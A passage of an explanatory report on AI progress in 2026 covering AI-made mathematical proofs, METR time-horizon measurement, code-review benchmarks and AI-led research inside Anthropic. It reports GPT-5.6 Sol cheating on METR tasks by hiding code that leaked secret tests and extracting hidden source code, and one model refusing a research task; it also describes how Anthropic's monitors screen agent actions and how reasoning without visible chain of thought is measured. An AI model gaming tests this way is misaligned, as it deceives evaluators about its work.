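| Who chose the problem | Mathematicians, after Strassen's result of 1969 | Mathematicians, more than half a century ago | Computer scientists, decades ago |
| Who had the main idea | OpenAI's AI | An internal Claude model | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who checked it | A proof checker; human researchers also re-proved the upper limit | Anthropic's researchers and several proof checkers | The three authors |
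| Who wrote it up | OpenAI, naming no individuals; Pass and others wrote their own versions | Claude, with Anthropic's researchers improving the presentation | The three authors |

People had chosen all these problems long before any model attempted them, so the proofs are little evidence of whether AI can pick a question worth years of work. It is less clear who decided to give each problem to a model, or how many other problems the models failed to solve.

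A better-documented case came a few months earlier. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the attempt failed, but that Claude improved a longstanding result on a related question. Anthropic added that Claude was at first sceptical of the finding, which it reached after "some encouraging prompts". The employee did not need to supply any mathematics, but did choose the problem and kept the model working when it might have stopped.

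### Other results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. It holds that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), apparently about this proof, credits a mathematician employed by Anthropic, with help from Claude. If so, a problem that the model had failed to solve in August was solved by a person and a model working together.

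OpenAI also proved in October that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted the computer-checked proof in November, but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (committee report by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

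OpenAI's AI settled what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in linear programming, the search for the best plan under fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of products from a given stock of materials. One result is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Every linear programming problem corresponds to a many-sided shape in high dimensions, and the conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two of the shape's corners. Huiberts described both results in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

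Another complaint about credit, besides the one about Yang–Mills, concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about which systems of polynomial equations can always be reversed. Claude had resolved it in July. In a statement quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who had been working on related material wrote that a draft of it had gone online in January 2025 without his knowledge, and that he understood it had since been fed into the AI models. He may be wrong about the models, since a draft can be public without a model having learned from it. But if unfinished human work did supply part of an idea, it would be too simple to say that the AI had the main idea. To credit any of these proofs fairly, someone who knows the literature has to trace where its ideas came from.

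### What a proof checker does

Experts can take months to check a difficult proof, and they sometimes miss errors. A proof checker is software that checks proofs mechanically. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, earlier results or a few basic assumptions called axioms.

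To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, an author defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. Given a = k + k and b = m + m, the author chooses k + m and shows by permitted rearrangements that a + b equals (k + m) + (k + m). The kernel checks each rearrangement. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", but the gap stays visible to anyone who looks for it. Proofs of research results work the same way, with thousands of steps.

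Go Check Yourself, a website that audits formal proofs, rebuilt Anthropic's proof about invariant subspaces from its 3,753 lines of Lean, without running any of the scripts that came with it. It checked the proof with three kernels written in different programming languages. It also searched all 55,855 definitions and results the proof depends on, and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. To test the check itself, it disallowed one of those axioms, and the kernel rejected the proof as expected.

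Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof whether the error is an honest mistake or a deliberate trick, which addresses both reasons for oversight, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. OpenAI published some of its other results without Lean proofs, and in October it withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found.

A checker cannot determine whether the formal statement matches what people meant. If Anthropic's statement had left out the word "closed", the problem would have been easy and the answer would have been yes. For any nonzero x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that the operator maps into itself, and this subspace is too small to be the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. A statement about Banach spaces would only have repeated what Enflo and Read knew in the 1980s. Go Check Yourself therefore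 unpacked each definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerned closed subspaces of a Hilbert space.

The proof of the 9/4 exponent has a small mismatch of this kind. OpenAI's written theorem covers algorithms that add, subtract, multiply and divide, but Maier found that the Lean version leaves out division. He does not think this matters much, because Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite number systems can do without division and keep the same exponent. Someone who knew the subject had to notice the difference and judge how serious it was. Still, the checker had saved most of the labour, because he was reading a short file instead of 111 pages.

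A checker also doesn't supply understanding, which is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Pass turned OpenAI's argument into an explicit algorithm, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of Claude's operator within days of its release. None of them was still needed to find out whether the theorems were true. It is unclear whether future readers will prefer explanations by people or by AI, but the spread of AI help in writing papers suggests that people may not keep the role of explaining proofs for long either.

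### Is the ability narrow?

Within mathematics, these abilities are hard to call narrow, because the results come from several distant fields and at least some contain new ideas. One example concerns the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four colours are not enough, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that five are not enough either. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) explains that OpenAI's proof shows that any successful five-colouring could be turned into a more orderly kind, and then that the orderly kind cannot exist. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had initially assumed that OpenAI's AI had found a bigger network by clever searching. In his view, searching had reached its limits and OpenAI had found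 the new approach that the problem needed.

The ability also extends to applied problems. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave single agents open problems in scheduling, network design and similar areas, and reported that they beat all human-designed software, usually in about half an hour. In a few cases the best answer was already in the literature, which the agents could search.

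One of Rybin's experiments shows that a correct answer may not be useful. He gave Astra a small image-recognition network and asked it to minimise a formula that measures the network's errors on a fixed set of pictures. The resulting network classified all of those pictures correctly, but it scored only about 70% on new pictures, against 85% for an ordinary version. Astra did what Rybin had asked, because he had deliberately posed the task as pure optimisation instead of asking for a good network. But as in the shop example, an engineer who wanted a working product would have had to notice that the formula was the wrong target.

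Physics offers a similar contrast. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A Stanford physicist also credited GPT-6 Astra with help on a paper about quantum gravity, and OpenAI's leaders shared it widely. But in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026), the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim argues that the paper solves none of the big problems that stalled its approach in the 1980s, sidestepping some and assuming others away. A human physicist wrote the paper, so this is weak evidence about what the model can do alone. It does show that a correct calculation settles little when the dispute is over which assumptions to make, since a proof checker cannot reject a bad choice of framework. Oppenheim thinks AI will probably get there eventually.

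Comparisons between models show the same pattern. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic recommends for the hardest technical projects, scored below the cheaper Opus 5.5 on two tests of office work in which a judge assesses the finished document. Fable 5.2 did make a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, so it does not lag in all practical work.

An overall score can hide such differences. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It does so by fitting an S-shaped curve σ, which runs from 0 to 1:

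expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's overall ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Since each model gets only one C, a model that is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at writing can get the same C as one that is good at both. Showing the difference requires a separate score for each field. GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the index, but it scored 17 points lower when Epoch graded both by hand on tasks from its own office (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

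These proofs don't refute the rival view, but it can no longer include the claim that AI cannot be original. Mathematics is close to an ideal case for AI working without people, because the famous problems are already chosen, most of the relevant knowledge is in print, and a machine can check the answer.

Other famous problems remain unsolved by AI. The "mass gap", the other half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, was still open in late November. It asks for a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. P versus NP was open in early December. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson wrote in November that he now felt a proof that P and NP differ was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who shares a blog with Gasarch, also believes they differ but sees no good approach to a proof. He stands by an old prediction that he will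 not live to see one "by man or machine".

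## Long software tasks: how far an agent gets before someone must check

After mathematics, software is the field best suited to AI working without people. Engineers can test programs automatically, although the tests cover only situations someone thought of. Software tasks range from one-line fixes to months of work, so researchers can measure how long a task an agent can finish alone. The results help show whether AI meets Amodei's condition that powerful AI works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.

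The research nonprofit METR introduced the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The horizon counts human labour, not the AI's working time, but many readers took it to mean that the models could work alone for 110 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, corrected this misreading in January (METR, 2026). When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

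### How METR measures it

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For scale, The Decoder reports that a person takes about 45 minutes to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, and about four hours to train an image model that resists attempts to fool it.

METR times the tasks by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours would give two hours. If a task has no usable timing, METR uses an estimate.

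Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length, which makes the step from one hour to two as large as the step from ten to twenty:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h50 is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that no single kind of problem dominates the fit.

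The newest model on METR's page, added in May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as it stood in October, lists it at 17.4 hours for 50% success and 3.1 hours for 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4-hour estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Alexander Barry, who has analysed METR's estimates, points out that this early version seems notably weaker than the one Anthropic launched in April.

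### From half the time to nineteen times in twenty

Few employers would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. The two published horizons are enough to work out the rest of the curve. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h50 / t)ᵇ

At 80% success the odds are four to one, so (h50 / h80)ᵇ = 4, and

b = ln 4 / ln(h50 / h80)

At 95% the odds are nineteen to one, which gives

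h95 = h50 × exp(−ln 19 / b)

For the early Mythos Preview, b is ln 4 / ln(17.4 / 3.1), or about 0.80. The 95% horizon is then 17.4 hours × exp(−3.66), or about 27 minutes. The model finishes two-day tasks half the time, but tasks must be about half an hour long for it to fail only once in twenty.

The last column of this table applies the same calculation to the other recent models in METR's file.

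| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 7 minutes |
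| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 27 minutes |

The ranking depends on the success rate required. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%, and by this calculation Gemini's could be more than three times as long at 95%. Someone who uses the headline 50% figure to choose a model to leave unattended could easily pick the wrong one.

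When METR published the Opus 4.6 result, commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% and 80% time horizons were diverging after years of moving together, and some suspected noise in the 50% figure. Their suspicion was probably justified, because the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 but less than six times for the early Mythos Preview, about the same ratio as for Opus 4.5.

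The 95% figures are rough because they extend a fitted curve to success rates for which METR has chosen not to publish horizons. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks or a different method could change the result greatly. Epoch AI made a similar extrapolation for an earlier model, whose horizons were an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, and estimated a 99% horizon of less than one minute.

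Estimates for Opus 4.6 show how easily such numbers change. METR first listed its 50% and 80% horizons at 870 and 63 minutes, which gives a 95% horizon of about three minutes. In March, METR (2026) published Barry's analysis of a mistake in the fitting. Correcting it produced the figures in the table and raises the 95% horizon to five minutes. A few odd failures on very short tasks had also flattened the fitted curve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, and the two new figures would put the 95% horizon above 20 minutes.

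### How often someone would have to look

Suppose a team gives an agent work that would take a person 40 hours, divided into pieces, and someone checks each piece before the agent starts the next. With the early Mythos Preview's horizons, the work would need two or three checks if the pieces were sized for a 50% success rate, about 13 for 80%, and about 90 for 95%. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, the work takes it eight hours, and at the 95% success rate someone has to check a piece about every five minutes.

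Frequent checking reduces the work thrown away. On average the team would discard 20 hours' worth at the 50% setting, eight at 80% and two at 95%. But the agent costs little to run, so discarding its work may not matter much. If a good set of tests can catch every failure, the team can reasonably give the agent long pieces and rerun or reassign the ones that fail. Short pieces are worth the extra checking when a failure would do a lot of damage or be hard to spot. A commenter on the forum post makes this point, noting that software is fairly easy to verify and can be backed up, whereas neither is true of a military operation.

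Long tasks can't always be divided into short ones. METR defines a task as a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent parts, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Dividing that work into half-hour pieces would take a person who understood the whole system, and the rival view expects people to keep doing this kind of coordination.

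Agents also complete long tasks more often than they would if each were a chain of independent short ones. By the fitted curve, the early Mythos Preview completes a one-hour task about 91% of the time. If a 16-hour task were sixteen such tasks in a row, and failing one meant failing the whole, the model would succeed about 22% of the time, but the curve gives 52%. Agents may be correcting some of their own mistakes. Another likely reason is that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

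This clustering affects how much a person has to check. If failures were random, a second attempt would usually fix them, but a person would have to check every task equally. If an agent always fails at certain tasks, retrying them is useless, but a supervisor who knew which tasks they were could leave the others alone. The time horizon doesn't show which tasks these are, because it averages over them and the tasks the agent can do.

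### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite, increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. A working week is longer than that, so if Amodei means weeks of human work, the suite cannot be used to test whether any model meets the "weeks" part of his definition.

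With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the horizon substantially. Barry removed the tasks whose text is public and found that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores looked legitimate. *How to game the METR plot* raised a broader worry about the 2025 results, which had only 14 tasks in the range where models were improving. It argued that companies were already concentrating on the skills the measure tests, so the trend was unlikely to carry over to other work, though it did not accuse them of targeting the measure.

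The human timings are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths within a factor of four. Because of this noise, METR is more likely to have overstated the length of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though he is very unsure of the size. Most of the alternatives he tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons, but the results stayed within METR's published ranges, which are wide.

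The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. Opus 4.5 did poorly on tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly in cybersecurity, and models sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few minutes or less. METR's curve has to slope downwards throughout, so it smooths over such dips. A single time horizon therefore doesn't show how uneven AI abilities are, even within software.

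The differences between fields are larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method, with rougher data, to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of 17 hours in software and a few minutes elsewhere.

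METR also acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The people it times have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who knew the code would often finish sooner, so a job that takes such an engineer eight hours may be well beyond a model with an eight-hour horizon.

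*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the measure is too harsh, because demanding the same success rate at every task length understates progress towards human level. People fail at long tasks too, and METR averages only the successful human times. On this view, a fair test would compare an agent's success rate on a two-day task with the share of experts who would finish it. That is a reasonable way to decide whether an agent can replace an engineer, but the agent's work would still need checking, because software teams commonly review their human engineers' work too.

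### When the agent cheats

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

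METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions as a result.

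The attempts that raise the estimate to 270 hours are ones in which the agent got around the rules, and a person who looked only at the test results would have passed them. So although 270 hours, as a measure of ability, would suggest that people could check far less often, these attempts give a separate reason for oversight. Before METR publishes a horizon, several human reviewers examine the attempts that software has flagged as suspicious.

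By October, METR's page had no entry newer than the one from May. Forecasters still use the trend, but no single number has replaced the horizon for the latest models. Tom Cunningham's July survey in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less formal research, covers measures that track how an agent's performance changes with the money spent on it and compare that performance with a human's. In November, METR still featured the horizon page on its website, beside a newer kind of study that assesses how much AI is speeding up research across a whole company.

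Other researchers have adapted the method to measure how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, which matters because overseers often read that reasoning for signs of misconduct. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes under this restriction. The researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. They are cautious about the estimate because their test also had few tasks left that Astra couldn't do.

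### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who must maintain it. In open-source projects, which make their code public, maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. In March, METR reported on changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. It found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR cautioned that the agents had received no human feedback, which might have made some of the rejected changes acceptable.

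The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they can write good code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an early version, in which the agent gets a copy of a project and works alone on one real problem. Hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers determine the score. The criteria cover whether the change does its job, breaks anything else, is clean, and follows the project's conventions. A change with even one fault classed as a "blocker" scores zero.

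Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison. If the new version treats blockers as the old one did, a change with a fault serious enough to stop a merge scores zero, so at least about half of the model's changes had no such fault. Version 1.1 used especially hard problems, so a maintainer might accept a larger share of the model's routine work.

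FrontierCode does not sort its problems by how long they take people, so a score of 49.1% is unrelated to a 50% time horizon. It is more informative about what a reviewer has to do. Someone who runs the tests can find a broken feature in seconds, but a reviewer has to read the code and know the project to see that a working change ignores how the rest of the project handles errors.

Some of this checking may become automated. When maintainers write down what they would reject, they turn part of their unwritten knowledge into criteria that a program or another model can use to score code. Developers can then train models on similar criteria.

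## AI research inside the labs: how much still passes through people

AI research is the kind of work that matters most to Amodei's forecast, because AI that could do it might repair its own weak spots. On the rival view, new bottlenecks will keep appearing as old ones disappear. How long each one lasts depends on who is removing it. Human researchers might need years to train a model that can detect when its own writing is dull, while thousands of copies of a capable model might need weeks. In that case, uneven ability would be a brief stage on the way to powerful AI.

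The models would first have to be good at research, though, including the parts nobody can score, such as deciding which problem is worth working on. If they are weak at those parts, the repairs can go only as fast as people can supply the judgement.

Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June, divides the company's work into engineering (including writing code and overseeing training) and research (including choosing and interpreting experiments). In engineering, people still supplied the goal but no longer had to supply the method. In research, Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In both kinds of work, Anthropic saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

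### Counting lines of code

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing by Anthropic cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Claude's share was above 80% in May, and in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

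The share of lines of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it does. Patel pointed out to Amodei in February that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for the machine, already write all software in a sense. Amodei agreed, and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He described harder milestones, in which AI would write all the code, then do 90% of a software engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then do all of them. He thought even that would not put engineers out of work immediately, because they could move to managing at a higher level.

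The amount of code can mislead in the same way. In June Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a guess that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

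Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case in which coding takes half the time in every project and the rest of the work cannot be sped up. If AI made coding instant, engineers would finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code, let alone a 45-fold one, means that they are also writing more code per project or taking on projects that need more of it.

Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is very unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save the company four years of wages.

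### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The term "leads" comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5.

At level 3 on Epoch's scale, AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a broad request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". It works with little or no human involvement only at level 5. So when Claude moves from collaborating to leading, it takes over much of the work of combining the parts, but people still set the goal and approve the result.

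The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part. Separate Claude models then assigned the levels, placing over 90% of the work at level 3 or higher and none at level 5.

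The raters were therefore models from the same family as the model doing the work, and they used a scale that Epoch calls "quite subjective". The records may also miss some decisions, such as two researchers agreeing over lunch to drop a project, and work of that kind is more likely to be human. These problems cast more doubt on the 26% figure than on the rise from under 1%, provided that Anthropic used the same method both times.

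Supervision of this work relied heavily on software. One monitor checked agents' actions before they took effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000 of them, about one in 47,000. A second system looked at finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those transcripts reached a human reviewer. A person may approve the final result of a task that Claude leads, but people see very few of the steps. The figures do not show how many bad actions both systems missed.

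Employees at Anthropic could not read everything their agents produced. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading all of their agents' output would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers began to put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

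Claude also reviews code before it enters Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic ran this reviewer over old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. This is an improvement, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs to run fewer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight research tasks, built from scratch, to measure this skill separately from programming. The details are secret so that models cannot train on the tasks, but the subjects include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

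The person or model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The person or model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The coding agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

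Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

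M = chip time the best expert needed / chip time the model needed

Both times measure how long it took to reach the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finished with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, M would be 2. Each model made six attempts per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the geometric mean over attempts and then over tasks. They compared some of the newest models with the older Opus 5.0 and converted the result into expert units.

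Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everybody hardly changed the figure. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempts. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

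A multiplier of 2.3 means that the model reached the same result in less than half the chip time, not that its final results were 2.3 times as good. Models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every contestant the research question, so TasteVal does not test the ability to choose a problem. It also supplies a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score visible. Without the scoring method, the model usually built its own test set, as a human researcher might.

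Another gap is in deciding which results to trust. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A lab that let such a model work alone could spend months building on results that were due to chance.

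The models' solutions were also conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of them, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' solutions did either, so the tasks may not call for invention. The mathematical proofs from the autumn are better evidence on whether AI can have new ideas.

TASTE, a test Anthropic published in August, comes closer to measuring how well models choose research problems. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answer on which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time, and models about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Those answers are based on the opinions of experienced researchers, so the test doesn't measure which proposals would have led to better discoveries, and a model with good but unusual taste would score badly.

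Anthropic has also examined 129 moments when its researchers were about to take a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. The rise between models is more informative than the 64% figure itself, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice could have been better, so the model did not have to beat good human decisions.

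In one project, Anthropic asked a group of AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on this problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work and with about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The method they found did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

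### Four estimates of the speed-up

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Some forecasters extrapolate this growth to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading lab would value more than all its human software engineers. Other estimates of coding uplift are far lower.

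| Estimate | What it covers | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic surveys, up to spring 2026 | Staff members' own output | Their impressions | 1.25 times, rising to 4 times |
| METR, early 2025 | Experienced developers' work | Comparison with and without AI | About 20% less productive |
| METR, later study | Developers' work | Comparison with and without AI | 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably too low |
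| Amodei, February 2026 | AI development as a whole | His guess | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

People's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In METR's first study, which Patel cited to Amodei, developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected to the report's staff survey because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's March poll was larger, covering 130 people from its research teams, and asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent reported producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was more doubtful, since its author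 would have expected powerful AI much sooner if the figure were right.

METR's later result errs in the other direction, understating the gains from AI. Developers who expect a lot from AI are less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it, so those who gain most tend not to take part. By February, METR (2026) was looking for better ways to measure AI's effect on developers' work.

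The tools also differed. METR's first study used models from early 2025, while respondents to the March poll were assessing a model that most of the world did not yet have, and they had rebuilt their working habits around it. A slowdown in early 2025 and a large gain a year later could both be real.

Amodei's 15–20% speedup is for AI development as a whole, much of which isn't writing code. An engineer may finish a program in a quarter of the time but then wait two days for a training run, so the model is ready hardly any sooner.

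### The part that does not speed up

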